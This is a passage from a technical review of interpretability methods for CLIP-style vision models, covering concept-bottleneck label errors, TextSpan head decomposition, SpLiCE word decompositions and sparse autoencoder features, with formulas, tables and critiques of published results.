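The trained layer classifies almost perfectly in every row, so class accuracy doesn't show the differences in concept quality. Applying the correct rule to Grounding DINO's labels did little better than guessing, which would give about 3 per cent. The 85 per cent concept accuracy in that row is probably misleading for the same reason as CLIP's 88 per cent on CUB, since Grounding DINO seldom detected the concepts that were present.

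Even in the first row, where the concepts are perfect, the trained layer scored 0.56 on a separate measure of leakage (zero means no leakage). Concept scores can therefore be correct while the final layer uses them for something else.

### Random errors and consistent errors

Labels with 25 per cent random errors produced nearly perfect concepts, while CLIP's labels, which were wrong about as often, produced poor ones. To see why, suppose a labeller gets a quarter of the "boat" labels wrong at random. Pictures with a boat then have an average label of 0.75, and pictures without one have an average of 0.25. The difference is half what it would be with correct labels, but a cut-off of 0.5 still separates the two groups. Suppose instead that the labeller marks "boat" whenever there is water. An empty lake then gets the label 1 every time, so more training pictures reinforce the mistake.

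Schmalwasser and colleagues express this with the label error $\delta_k(x)$, which is the machine's label for concept $k$ minus the true one. If $f_j(x)$ is the $j$-th activation of the network, training on the machine's labels gives the right weights when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_k(x)\,f_j(x)\big]=0\quad\text{for every } j.$$

Errors unrelated to the activations satisfy this condition because their effects cancel on average. In the boat example, the errors occur where the "water" activations are high, so the products add up. Random flips of yes-or-no labels don't satisfy the condition exactly, since a flip always moves the label away from the truth, which is related to the activations. Such flips mainly weaken the weights, whereas consistent errors make the weights detect the wrong concept.

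This suggests measuring both the size of the label errors and their correlation with the activations. On both Elements and CUB, the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO correlated with the activations, while random errors did not noticeably correlate with them. But the correlation is a poor way to choose a labeller. It was lowest for Grounding DINO (0.142) and highest for DINOv3 (0.155), so the team calls Grounding DINO preferable by this criterion. Yet the correct rule reached 4 per cent with Grounding DINO's labels and 78 per cent with DINOv3's. Calculating the correlation also requires true concept labels, which are usually missing.

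Another measure is the cosine between the direction learned for a concept and a reference direction learned from true labels. It was 0.02 for the model with random label errors, whose concepts were 98 per cent accurate, and 0.97 for a model whose concepts were 70 per cent accurate. Very different directions can evidently detect the same concept, so a low cosine doesn't show that a concept is wrong.

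The measure for dataset shift is more useful. The team trains a simple classifier to distinguish the activations of the concept images from those of the task images. If the classifier's error rate is $\epsilon$, the estimated distance between the datasets is $2(1-2\epsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it makes no errors. On Elements, this distance had a correlation above 0.9 with the drop in concept accuracy on the new images. On CUB and Broden, a labelled collection of everyday images, the correlation was above 0.85, though two datasets are a small test. The measure requires no concept labels for the task images, so a team can calculate it before relying on borrowed concepts.

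### Short lists, sparse weights and human correction

Defenders of concept models can reply that random words succeed only when a class may use hundreds of scores. Reproducing an arbitrary class vector of 512 numbers by combining random directions generally takes about 512 non-zero weights. Label-Free CBM allows about 30 per class, so each class needs a few concepts that fit it well. This sparsity also makes explanations readable. Without it, Label-Free CBM's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 72.0 to 74.1 per cent, but in one explanation of a poodle the ten largest contributions accounted for almost none of the score.

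This defence is valid but limited, because training can still select each class's 30 concepts from 4,505. In their random-projection tests, Schmalwasser and colleagues also used a penalty that encourages sparse weights, and random directions still performed almost as well as named concepts. A fair comparison has to match the number of concepts each class uses, which measures such as the number of effective concepts (NEC) make possible.

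Yan, Wang and colleagues set a stricter limit by shortening the whole list, with a search that selects a few attributes from GPT-3's pool. A classifier using 32 of them identified 200 bird species with 60.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 40.6 per cent for 32 picked from the pool at random. With eight attributes, asking GPT-3 for "useless" visual features lowered accuracy from 31.7 to 19.6 per cent.

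Even so, the scores for a short list of attributes can carry information beyond what the attributes describe. Attributes written for ImageNet's classes did as well on the birds as attributes written for the birds (60.4 per cent accuracy with 32 attributes), though ImageNet includes birds. One of the 32 selected attributes begins "male mallards have a green head", which names a species. Sixteen attributes scored by CLIP also slightly outperformed all 312 human yes-or-no labels, by 48.6 to 47.4 per cent. Yan, Wang and colleagues explain this by noise in the human labels, but leakage through CLIP's graded scores could also contribute.

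The other argument for these classifiers is that people can inspect the final layer and repair it. Oikarinen and colleagues found that their model had labelled a hamper as a shopping basket, so they raised the weight of "made of rope or string" for hampers and lowered it for shopping baskets. Five such edits changed 10 of about 4.5 million weights. They corrected 38 predictions on the ImageNet validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 71.98 to 72.02 per cent. The gain is tiny, and the team kept edits that helped on those same images, but few ordinary networks allow such a specific repair.

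People can also correct a single score. When the model mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, setting the score for "a hat" to zero produced the right answer. This shows that the score affected the decision, which a plausible list of attributes can't show, but it doesn't show that the score measured hats. In the two-dimensional example, setting "striped" to zero would lower the strawberry score from 5 to 3, even though the name was arbitrary.

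Saralajew and colleagues point out that this matters when a person corrects a score. If the score for "curved beak" actually follows the species as a whole, the final layer has been trained to use it as evidence of the species. Someone who changes the score to match the beak may therefore move the prediction in a direction that the beak doesn't justify.

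## Splitting an image embedding into parts

A classifier trained on attribute scores can predict well even when the attribute names are nonsense. The two methods in this section instead split the embedding that CLIP computed for an image into parts and use words to describe them. Gandelsman and colleagues split the embedding according to which components of the network produced each part. SpLiCE, by Bhalla and colleagues, expresses it as a weighted sum of word vectors.

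### The embedding as a sum of contributions

The first method works on versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer. The encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. It also adds an extra vector, the class token, whose final value becomes the output. Each layer has two steps. First, several attention heads running in parallel move information between positions. Then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately.

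Neither step overwrites the vectors. Each adds its result to what is already there, an arrangement called a residual connection. Let $z_0$ be the class token at the start, and let $a_l$ and $m_l$ be what the attention step and the MLP of layer $l$ add to it. After one layer the class token is $z_0+a_1+m_1$, after two it is $z_0+a_1+m_1+a_2+m_2$, and so on. CLIP multiplies the final result by a matrix $P$ to get the embedding, so after $L$ layers

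$$f(x)=Pz_0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}Pa_l+\sum_{l=1}^{L}Pm_l.$$

The attention terms split further. Each attention step adds up the outputs of its heads, and each head's output is itself a weighted sum over positions in the image:

$$Pa_l=\sum_{h}\sum_{i}c_{i,l,h},$$

where $c_{i,l,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ contributes from position $i$. Adding over positions gives the total for one head. Adding over layers and heads gives the total for one patch.

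All these contributions are vectors in the space that CLIP's text embeddings share, so they can account for a decision. If $c_k$ runs over all the terms, the lead of strawberry over raspberry is

$$\hat f(x)\cdot(w_{\text{strawberry}}-w_{\text{raspberry}})=\frac{1}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}\sum_k c_k\cdot(w_{\text{strawberry}}-w_{\text{raspberry}}).$$

For example, if the lead were 0.030, one head might add 0.004 and another might subtract 0.002, and all the contributions would sum to 0.030.

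Before multiplying by $P$, many versions of CLIP apply layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates and divides by their spread. This complicates the sum because both numbers depend on the whole vector. Gandelsman and colleagues record them for each image, treat them as constants and share the leftover constant term equally among the contributions. The sum stays exact for that image, but the equal sharing is a convention. Actually removing a head from the network would also change the spread, which would rescale every other contribution.

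### Which layers write to the output

To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced a term with its average over the ImageNet validation images and measured the drop in accuracy. The replacement, which they call mean-ablation, removes only the part of the term that varies from image to image.

Replacing the contributions of all the MLPs lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.2 to 67.0 per cent in a small model (ViT-B/16), from 75.3 to 74.1 in a larger one (ViT-L/14) and from 78.0 to 76.3 in the largest (ViT-H/14). Replacing the attention layers also made little difference until the last four were replaced too, when accuracy dropped sharply.

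Early layers may still affect the output indirectly, because the experiment changes only what a layer adds directly to the output, not what it passes on to later layers. A late head that adds information about colour may depend on computation anywhere earlier in the network. The decomposition therefore identifies which component added something to the embedding, but not what in the picture caused it to do so.

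The split by patches needs the same caution. By the last four layers, attention has already mixed information between positions, so a patch's contribution may come from elsewhere in the picture. Still, the dot product of each patch's total with a text vector gives a heatmap that outlines objects well. On 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn outlines, these heatmaps classified 75.2 per cent of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 70.3 per cent for the best of six other methods.

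### How TextSpan labels a head

In ViT-L/14, each head contributes a vector of 768 numbers, which is no easier to interpret than the full embedding. TextSpan, the labelling procedure of Gandelsman and colleagues, searches for sentences whose text embeddings account for how a head's output varies between images.

TextSpan starts by collecting an attention head's outputs for many images. It then computes the dot product of every output with each of 3,498 general image descriptions written by ChatGPT. The description whose dot products vary most across the images becomes the head's first label. TextSpan removes that description's direction from all the outputs and remaining descriptions, then repeats the search, so each new label accounts for variation that the earlier ones did not capture.

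For a set $\mathcal T$ of chosen descriptions, the quantity it tries to maximise is

$$V(\mathcal T)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal T}(c_k-\bar c)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $c_1,\dots,c_K$ are the head's outputs for $K$ images, $\bar c$ is their average, and $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal T}$ keeps only the part of a vector that the descriptions can express. No formula gives the best set, so TextSpan picks one description at a time. It uses variation instead of size because a head that added the same large vector to every image could not help to tell the images apart.

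The table shows some of the top descriptions for five heads in ViT-L/14.

| What the head seems to track | Some of its top five descriptions |
|---|---|
| Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
| Shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |
| Location | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| Number | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 3" |
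| Nothing obvious | "A bowl", "Nostalgic pathways", "Reflective ocean view" |

Even the clear cases need careful interpretation. The "number" head responds both to descriptions of six people and to descriptions of a printed numeral, which look different in a picture. Descriptions of colour fill the top five places for at least four heads, so there is no single colour head.

Gandelsman and colleagues checked the labels by retrieving the images whose output from a given head best matched that head's top description, and the images usually fitted the description. They also combined the splits by head and by patch. In a picture of Paris, the patches that matched the label "Photo taken in Paris, France" were those showing the Eiffel Tower. These checks are encouraging but mostly informal.

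They also tested how much of the model's behaviour the descriptions preserve. They replaced the output of each head in the last four layers with the part that 60 descriptions could express, and everything else with averages. Accuracy was 72.8 per cent, compared with 75.3 for the full model.

This result supports the labels less than it seems to. Each head in ViT-L/14 computes its output from 64 numbers, so the output can vary in only about 64 directions. Sixty independent descriptions cover nearly all of those directions whatever the descriptions mean, for the same reason that 512 random phrases could replace a list of bird attributes. A better argument for the labels is that ChatGPT's descriptions preserved more accuracy than common words or random vectors at every list length from 10 to 60.

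The sum over heads is exact, but a label such as "colour head" only roughly summarises a few descriptions from a list of 60. Gandelsman and colleagues say that some heads have no clear role, perhaps because the head doesn't track any coherent property, the pool of descriptions lacks the right one, or several heads have a clear role only in combination. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) raises another difficulty, using photographs of birds on land or water. A head labelled with a type of background may hold information about the background alone or about its association with a type of bird, and TextSpan's descriptions don't distinguish the two.

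### How consistent the labels are

*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (Madasu, Lal and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a single label fits a head. The researchers ran TextSpan on the last four layers of six models. They then showed ChatGPT five hand-labelled examples and had it name the property that each head's descriptions share. The association score is the share of heads for which the researchers judged that at least three descriptions fit the label. The entanglement score measures how often different heads get the same label, and is zero when none do.

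| Model | Training data | Association (higher is clearer) | Entanglement (lower is clearer) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp | 0.145 | 0.520 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 0.354 | 0.500 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 0.166 | 0.541 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 0.453 | 0.359 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 0.562 | 0.343 |

Madasu and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to interpret. The trend is clear among the models trained on public data, but among OpenAI's models the association score barely rises, from 0.437 for the coarsest small model to 0.453 for the large one. Even in the best case, about 44 per cent of heads fail a fairly lenient test. Published examples of heads for shape or colour therefore come from the more readable part of the model.

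A head can have a consistent label without mattering to the model's predictions. In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) counted how many of each head's five top descriptions fit its label, accepting a match only if three language models agreed. They then compared the effect of switching off heads that scored five with the effect of switching off heads that scored zero or one.

In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, switching off the consistent heads lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 68.2 to 51.7 per cent, while switching off the inconsistent ones lowered it only to 65.4. The effect was small in OpenAI's ViT-L/14, where accuracy fell from 78.3 to 75.7 per cent without the consistent heads and to 77.6 without the inconsistent ones. ViT-L/14 did show a clear difference on a test of recognising countries, where accuracy fell from 31.9 to 23.2 per cent without the consistent heads and to 30.6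 without the inconsistent ones.

Switching off the consistent heads also did more damage than switching off the same number of randomly chosen other heads. But position in the network could explain part of this difference, because late layers make most of the direct contributions to the output and the random comparison apparently did not match heads by layer. In the paper's few examples, the fully consistent heads are all in the last two layers of their model, while two of the three inconsistent heads are in the layer just before those.

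### Single neurons

Attention heads are large components, and smaller ones might be easier to label cleanly. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) studies individual neurons in the MLPs. A neuron adds almost nothing directly to the output, and removing it reveals little because other neurons compensate. The paper therefore measures what each neuron contributes through later attention heads.

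For each neuron, this contribution was significant for fewer than 2 per cent of images, and a single direction in CLIP's embedding space approximated it well. That direction was then written as a weighted sum of text embeddings, and preserving nearly all of the model's accuracy took 128 texts per neuron. The words for one neuron include "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", while its descriptions mention a pinstriped suit and a bullmastiff's neck folds. Many neurons mix unrelated things in this way, so splitting the embedding into smaller parts did not make the labels simpler.

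The texts do contain information about the model. The team used them to find words that CLIP associates with the wrong class, then generated pictures containing the things those words name. Across five two-way classification tasks, CLIP misclassified between 5% and 23% of these pictures, compared with at most about 1% when the words came from randomly chosen neurons.

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) automates component decomposition for vision transformers other than CLIP's. It maps the parts into CLIP's space so that text can describe them.

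### Rebuilding the embedding from words

SpLiCE uses only the finished embedding, not the network's components, and rebuilds it from a few weighted words. The vocabulary is the same for every task. Bhalla and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent single words and 5,000 most frequent two-word phrases from the captions in LAION-400M, a large public collection of images and texts. They filtered out unsafe content and dropped terms so that no two remaining terms had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

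Before fitting, SpLiCE has to correct an offset. CLIP's image embeddings cluster in one region of the space and its text embeddings in another. For a set of photographs and captions, two random images or two random captions had a cosine of about 0.3 on average, while a random image and caption had a cosine of about zero. A sum of word vectors with positive weights would stay in the text region and never reach the images. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image embedding $\mu_{\text{img}}$ from each image and the average word embedding $\mu_{\text{con}}$ from each word, then scales the results to length 1:

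$$z=\frac{\hat f(x)-\mu_{\text{img}}}{\lVert \hat f(x)-\mu_{\text{img}}\rVert},\qquad c_j=\frac{g(t_j)-\mu_{\text{con}}}{\lVert g(t_j)-\mu_{\text{con}}\rVert}.$$

With the word vectors $c_j$ as the columns of a matrix $C$, the weights $w$ solve

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \lVert Cw-z\rVert^2+2\lambda\sum_j w_j.$$

The first term measures how badly the words reproduce the image vector. The second increases with the total weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer words in the list. To return to CLIP's own space, SpLiCE adds $\mu_{\text{img}}$ back to $Cw$ and rescales the result.

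The weights can't be negative because a negative weight on "tiger" would be hard to interpret. CLIP also doesn't represent negation as an opposite direction. The embeddings of a word and the same word preceded by "not" had an average cosine similarity of 0.87, or 0.61 after centring. Allowing negative weights improved the reconstruction slightly but made the words less like human captions of the same pictures.

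Because of the centring, the words describe only how an image differs from the average image, while the class scores also include the average image's similarity to each class. When Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average itself, they got "closeup", "flickr" and "posed". The average therefore seems to hold little specific content, but it could still favour one class over another by the same amount in every picture.

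### Short lists, good accuracy and poor reconstruction

In most experiments, SpLiCE used 5 to 20 words per image. The next table compares CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, in per cent, with the accuracy of embeddings rebuilt from longer lists of 20 to 35 words.

| Dataset | CLIP | Rebuilt from words |
|---|---:|---:|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 90 | 86 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 67 | 66 |
| STL10 (10 everyday classes) | 96 | 96 |
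| VOC 2007 (everyday objects) | 92 | 83 |

With 512 words per image, accuracy on ImageNet equalled CLIP's 55.2 per cent. But this version of CLIP has embeddings of 512 numbers, so the list of words has as many entries as the embedding it explains.

The reconstruction was much less successful. The vocabulary of real words often rebuilt the original embeddings no better than random vectors did, as measured by cosine similarity, although it gave far higher accuracy. Bhalla and colleagues think this is because the words capture the meaning of a picture but leave out "noise" unrelated to it.

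That may be partly right, but the accuracy may also come from class names in the vocabulary, since many of them are common words. If the list for a photograph includes "lion", the rebuilt embedding will be close to that of "a photo of a lion". Bhalla and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet rose significantly when they added its class names, many of them names of species, to the vocabulary. A list can therefore preserve the prediction by including the class name, without giving the properties that led to it.

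SpLiCE returns mostly nouns. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that "lemon" is a shorter way to express "yellow" and "fruit", so the penalty on weight favours it. For the strawberry in the first section, SpLiCE is therefore likely to return a word like "strawberries" before "red" or "seeds". The results can be more informative for rare classes. For the curly-coated retriever, SpLiCE returns "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which together describe the breed well.

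Some high-ranking words don't describe the class itself. "Lilac flowers" ranks high for the monarch butterfly, and nearly half of that class's validation images contain purple flowers. "Doll" ranks high for the kimono class, but the pictures show real people, so the weight can't mean that CLIP detected a doll. It may reflect an association that CLIP learned from captions, or just a direction that improved the fit.

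The method also assumes that CLIP's embeddings combine roughly by addition. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image. The best weighted sum of the separate embeddings used nearly equal weights, as expected, but its cosine similarity with the combined image's embedding was only about 0.76. The sum therefore leaves about 42 per cent of that embedding's squared length unexplained ($1-0.76^2$), so addition is a rough approximation even in a simple case.

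In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) argue that requiring text vectors to reproduce image vectors is too strict, because the two kinds of embedding have different geometries. They also object that SpLiCE fits each image separately. Their method, GRACE, learns one mapping for all images and is designed to preserve the similarities between them. This is reasonable for describing a collection, but it relaxes the requirement that the words reproduce the specific vector used to make a prediction.

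### How two words can trade places

SpLiCE computes its weights by an optimisation that runs after CLIP has finished, so a weight of 0.2 for "lemon" is not a measurement of a value inside CLIP. Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) make the same point in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, where they apply SpLiCE to text prompts, and warn that related words can replace one another in the fit.

For example, suppose the centred vectors in two dimensions are $(0.999,\,0.045)$ for "sofa" and $(0.999,\,-0.045)$ for "couch", so their cosine is about 0.996. The image vector is $(1,0)$, halfway between them, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The last column gives the quantity that SpLiCE minimises.

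| Weight on "sofa" | Weight on "couch" | Cosine with the image | Error plus penalty |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.3616 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.999 | 0.3616 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.000 | 0.3603 |

The first two rows fit equally well, although one explanation lists only "sofa" and the other only "couch". The even split is the best solution, but by less than half a per cent. If the image vector moves to $(1,\,0.05)$, the best solution becomes "sofa" alone, and at $(1,\,-0.05)$ it becomes "couch" alone. These two image vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.995, but their explanations share no words.

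The problem is instability more than exact ties between solutions. SpLiCE uses a type of optimisation called the lasso. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) reviews results showing that if the vectors come from a continuous distribution, the lasso solution is unique with probability one, even when there are far more vectors than dimensions. Exact ties need special circumstances, such as two identical word vectors. But a unique solution can still be only marginally better than a very different one.

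SpLiCE's filter would remove either "sofa" or "couch", and swapping one for the other would not harm a reader's understanding. But the filter compares words only in pairs, so it can keep a word that a combination of others could replace. For example, let "yellow" be $(1,0)$, "fruit" be $(0,1)$ and "lemon" be $(0.71,\,0.71)$. No pair has a cosine above 0.71, so all three stay in the vocabulary. An image vector of $(0.71,\,0.71)$ is then fitted perfectly either by "lemon" with a weight of 1 or by "yellow" and "fruit" with weights of 0.71 each.

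One list names the object and the other gives two of its properties, so the choice between them changes the explanation. The penalty favours "lemon" because its total weight is 1, compared with 1.42 for the two properties. CLIP's embedding is the same in both cases, so the absence of "yellow" from the list is no evidence that colour played no part in the prediction.

### Checking the words against the embedding

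TextSpan and SpLiCE both take their words from outside CLIP, and neither can name something that its word list lacks. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which applies a similar decomposition to CLIP's weights instead of its embeddings, finds some directions that correspond to nudity and violence. Both word lists exclude unsafe content, so either method would have to describe such a direction with other words or leave it out.

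Unlike a list written by GPT-3, though, these descriptions come with a target, the vector that CLIP computed. Anyone can rebuild the embedding from the words and see what is missing. If $\tilde f$ is the rebuilt embedding and $r=\hat f-\tilde f$ is the remainder, strawberry's lead over raspberry splits exactly into

$$\tilde f\cdot(w_{\text{strawberry}}-w_{\text{raspberry}})\;+\;r\cdot(w_{\text{strawberry}}-w_{\text{raspberry}}).$$

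Suppose the lead is 0.030. If the rebuilt embedding contributes 0.027 of that, it accounts for most of the decision. If it contributes 0.005, most of the decision depends on something the words left out, even if they describe the picture well. The same calculation works for TextSpan if we replace each head's output with the part its descriptions express.

Passing this check would show that the words fit the embedding, but "lemon" would pass as easily as "yellow" and "fruit". Passing would also not show that the encoder responded to the yellow in the picture, because the embedding would be the same whatever caused it.

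## Features learned by sparse autoencoders and how they are named

SpLiCE rebuilds an embedding from words that people chose before looking at the model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also rebuilds the embedding from a few directions, but it learns those directions from the model's activations, and people name them afterwards. This kind of explanation can fail because a direction doesn't represent any single thing, or because it represents one thing but people gave it the wrong name.

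### Why single neurons mix meanings

Many of a model's neurons, the individual numbers in its activation vectors, are hard to name because they respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al., 2025) shows a CLIP neuron that is highly active for objects as different as mobile phones and rulers.

A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more things than it has neurons, by giving each thing a direction that runs across several neurons. For example, suppose a layer with two neurons represents three things by these directions:

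$$\text{phone}=(0.5,\,0.87),\qquad \text{ruler}=(0.5,\,-0.87),\qquad \text{parrot}=(-1,\,0).$$

The first neuron has the value 0.5 for both a phone and a ruler, so no single name fits it. But the three directions separate the objects. Each has a dot product of 1 with itself and about −0.5 with each of the others. If we compute all three dot products for a picture of a phone and set the negative ones to zero, we get 1 for "phone" and 0 for the other two.

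This works only when few things are present at once. A phone and a ruler together give the vector (1, 0), from which the procedure recovers the right pair at half strength, 0.5 for each. If all three objects are present, their vectors cancel and the procedure detects none of them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE applies this idea without knowing the directions in advance. Its encoder turns an activation vector $v$ into a longer list of feature strengths $z$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $v$ from that list:

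$$z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=b+W_{\text{dec}}\,z=b+\sum_k z_k\,p_k .$$

The matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $b$ are learned. The vector $p_k$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction that feature $k$ adds to the reconstruction. Pach and colleagues trained SAEs with 1 to 64 times as many features as the original vector had entries.

In the simplest version, $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero (a function called ReLU), and training minimises

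$$\lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k z_k .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Training requires only a large set of images, without labels.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of active features. Suppose one feature with a direction of length 1 is active, and a strength of $a$ would fit the vector best. Minimising $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$ gives $z=a-\lambda/2$, which is less than $a$. A top-k SAE avoids this by keeping the $k$ largest values of $z$ and setting the others to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of images, so a complicated image can use more features than a simple one. A Matryoshka SAE arranges its features in nested groups and trains each group to rebuild the vector by itself, with larger groups adding detail.

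SpLiCE solves a new optimisation problem for every image, whereas an SAE is optimised during training, and its encoder then computes each image's features in one step.

### What an active feature tells us

When feature $k$ is active, the activation vector matched one of the encoder's learned patterns strongly enough, and the SAE's approximation of the vector includes $z_k p_k$. If the SAE was trained on CLIP's final embedding, we can also calculate the feature's contribution to strawberry's lead over raspberry, using the formula for attention heads with $z_k p_k$ in place of a head's contribution. The features' contributions add up to the whole lead only if we include those of the offset $b$ and the part of the vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct. That part can be large. With a limit of 20 active features per image, one of the Matryoshka SAEs that Pach and colleagues trained accounted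 for 66.8 per cent of the variance in CLIP's activations. The figure was 31.3 per cent with a limit of 1 and 74.9 per cent with a limit of 50.

The SAE is separate from CLIP, and training it doesn't change CLIP's predictions. A feature can therefore be active even if CLIP doesn't use that direction for anything. Researchers study whether CLIP uses a feature by removing or strengthening it. The direction may also have no meaning, and Rao and colleagues note that sparsity doesn't guarantee features that people can interpret. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, and researchers hope that meaningful features are the most efficient way to achieve it.

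### Measuring whether a feature stands for one thing

Pach and colleagues proposed a monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images are that activate a feature. A separate vision model, DINOv2, gives the similarity $s_{nm}$ of each pair of images. The feature's activations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, giving $\tilde a_n$ for image $n$, and the score is the average similarity weighted by the activations:

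$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\ne m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\ne m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m}.$$

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With that formula, a feature active for one image in a thousand would score almost zero no matter how similar its images were, so the high scores in the paper are only possible with the weighted average.

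The table gives the highest score that any single unit reached at the output of CLIP's image encoder.

| Units | Same width as CLIP's layer | 4 times wider | 16 times wider | 64 times wider |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP's own neurons | 0.01 | – | – | – |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The highest score among tens of thousands of features is weak evidence, since a feature active only for two copies of the same photograph would score 1. The comparison across all units is more useful. Even when the SAE was no wider than the layer, about 90 per cent of the Matryoshka features scored higher than CLIP's neurons. Typical scores rose with width until the SAE was four times as wide as the layer, then fell, eventually below those of the narrowest SAE.

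But the score is biased against ordinary neurons. A neuron usually has a middling value for every image, so after rescaling, nearly every pair gets a substantial weight. Its score is then close to the average similarity of two random images, even if the images that activate it most all show koalas. An SAE feature is exactly zero for most images, so only the images that activate it count. Some of the gap between 0.01 and 0.82 must come from this difference in sparsity.

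To check the score against human judgement, the team showed people two grids of 16 images, each containing the images that activated one unit most strongly, and asked, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" The 71 participants answered 1,000 of these questions, with three answers to each. The majority chose the unit with the higher score 79.0 per cent of the time. Agreement was 55.7 per cent, close to chance, when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5 per cent when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

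So the score tracks what people see in the images that activate a feature most strongly, but visual similarity may be the wrong standard for explanations based on attributes. The highest-scoring features in the paper's examples respond to close-ups of koalas and to hockey, which are nearly classes. A feature that responded to striped zebras, shirts and awnings would represent a single property, but DINOv2 would presumably rate those images as quite different. Choosing features by this score could therefore remove those that represent attributes such as "striped" or "has seeds".

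### Building sparsity into CLIP

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, avoided the separate autoencoder by training a CLIP-style model whose embeddings are already sparse. They set negative numbers in the embedding to zero and made it 72 times as long as usual, with 55,296 numbers. In the main version, only 0.66 per cent of these were active for a typical input.

The sparse model was about as accurate as an ordinary model trained for comparison, averaging 75.6 per cent against 75.1 over six general image-classification benchmarks. It was slightly worse on ImageNet (77.1 against 78.0) and at finding the image that matches a caption (43.7 against 45.5). The team suspects that it mainly captures the main subject of a picture, whereas captions often mention several things. By contrast, replacing an existing CLIP model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction lowered accuracy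 by one or two points.

The team compared interpretability using clarity, the average similarity of the images that activate a feature, this time measured with OpenAI's CLIP. On ImageNet, an even sparser version of the model scored 0.559, and two published SAEs scored 0.519 and 0.521. All three scores are modest improvements over the dataset's baseline of 0.485.

The main advantage for explanation is that the features account for the entire similarity score between an image and a text. The features are the model's actual output, and the score is a sum over those active in both the image and the text. However, this is a newly trained model, so its features can't explain the predictions of the CLIP models that people already use.

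Qin and colleagues also point out that most SAEs for ordinary CLIP are limited by being trained only on image activations. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on both image and text embeddings in 2025, most features were active for only one of the two. A feature that is active for photographs of strawberries may thus stay at zero for the word "strawberry". Its direction can still affect the similarity score, but we can't confirm its name by giving the name to the text encoder and checking whether the feature becomes active.

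### One set of features for one model

SAE features are also specific to the model whose activations the SAE was trained on. Morelli and colleagues trained a top-k SAE on CLIP's image embeddings, then applied it unchanged to fine-tuned versions of the same model. The table shows how much of the variance the SAE left unexplained and how much the active features overlapped with those of the original model.

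| Model | Variance not explained | Feature overlap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original CLIP | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Fine-tuned weights averaged with the originals (WiSE-FT) | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the embedding | 0.23 | 0.67 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the SAE's reconstruction was worse than no reconstruction at all, which is why the unexplained share exceeds 1. An SAE that no longer fits a model can't be used to determine which concepts the model still has, because the same concepts could survive in different directions. Morelli and colleagues therefore go too far when they interpret the overlap of 0.19 as the loss of about 80 per cent of CLIP's concepts. The result does show that researchers should check the reconstruction error before applying a list of named features to a fine-tuned model.

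In the last row, a third of the features changed even though the penalty kept the embeddings almost the same and the SAE still fitted them. The team concludes that the model adapted the features it uses. Top-k selection could also explain the change, because a tiny shift in the embedding can push one feature below the cut-off and another above it, much as SpLiCE can switch between "sofa" and "couch".

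The team's own method, SAE-FT, keeps the features usable by adding two penalties during fine-tuning. If $\Delta r$ is the change in an image's embedding and $\Delta s$ the change in its feature strengths, the added loss is

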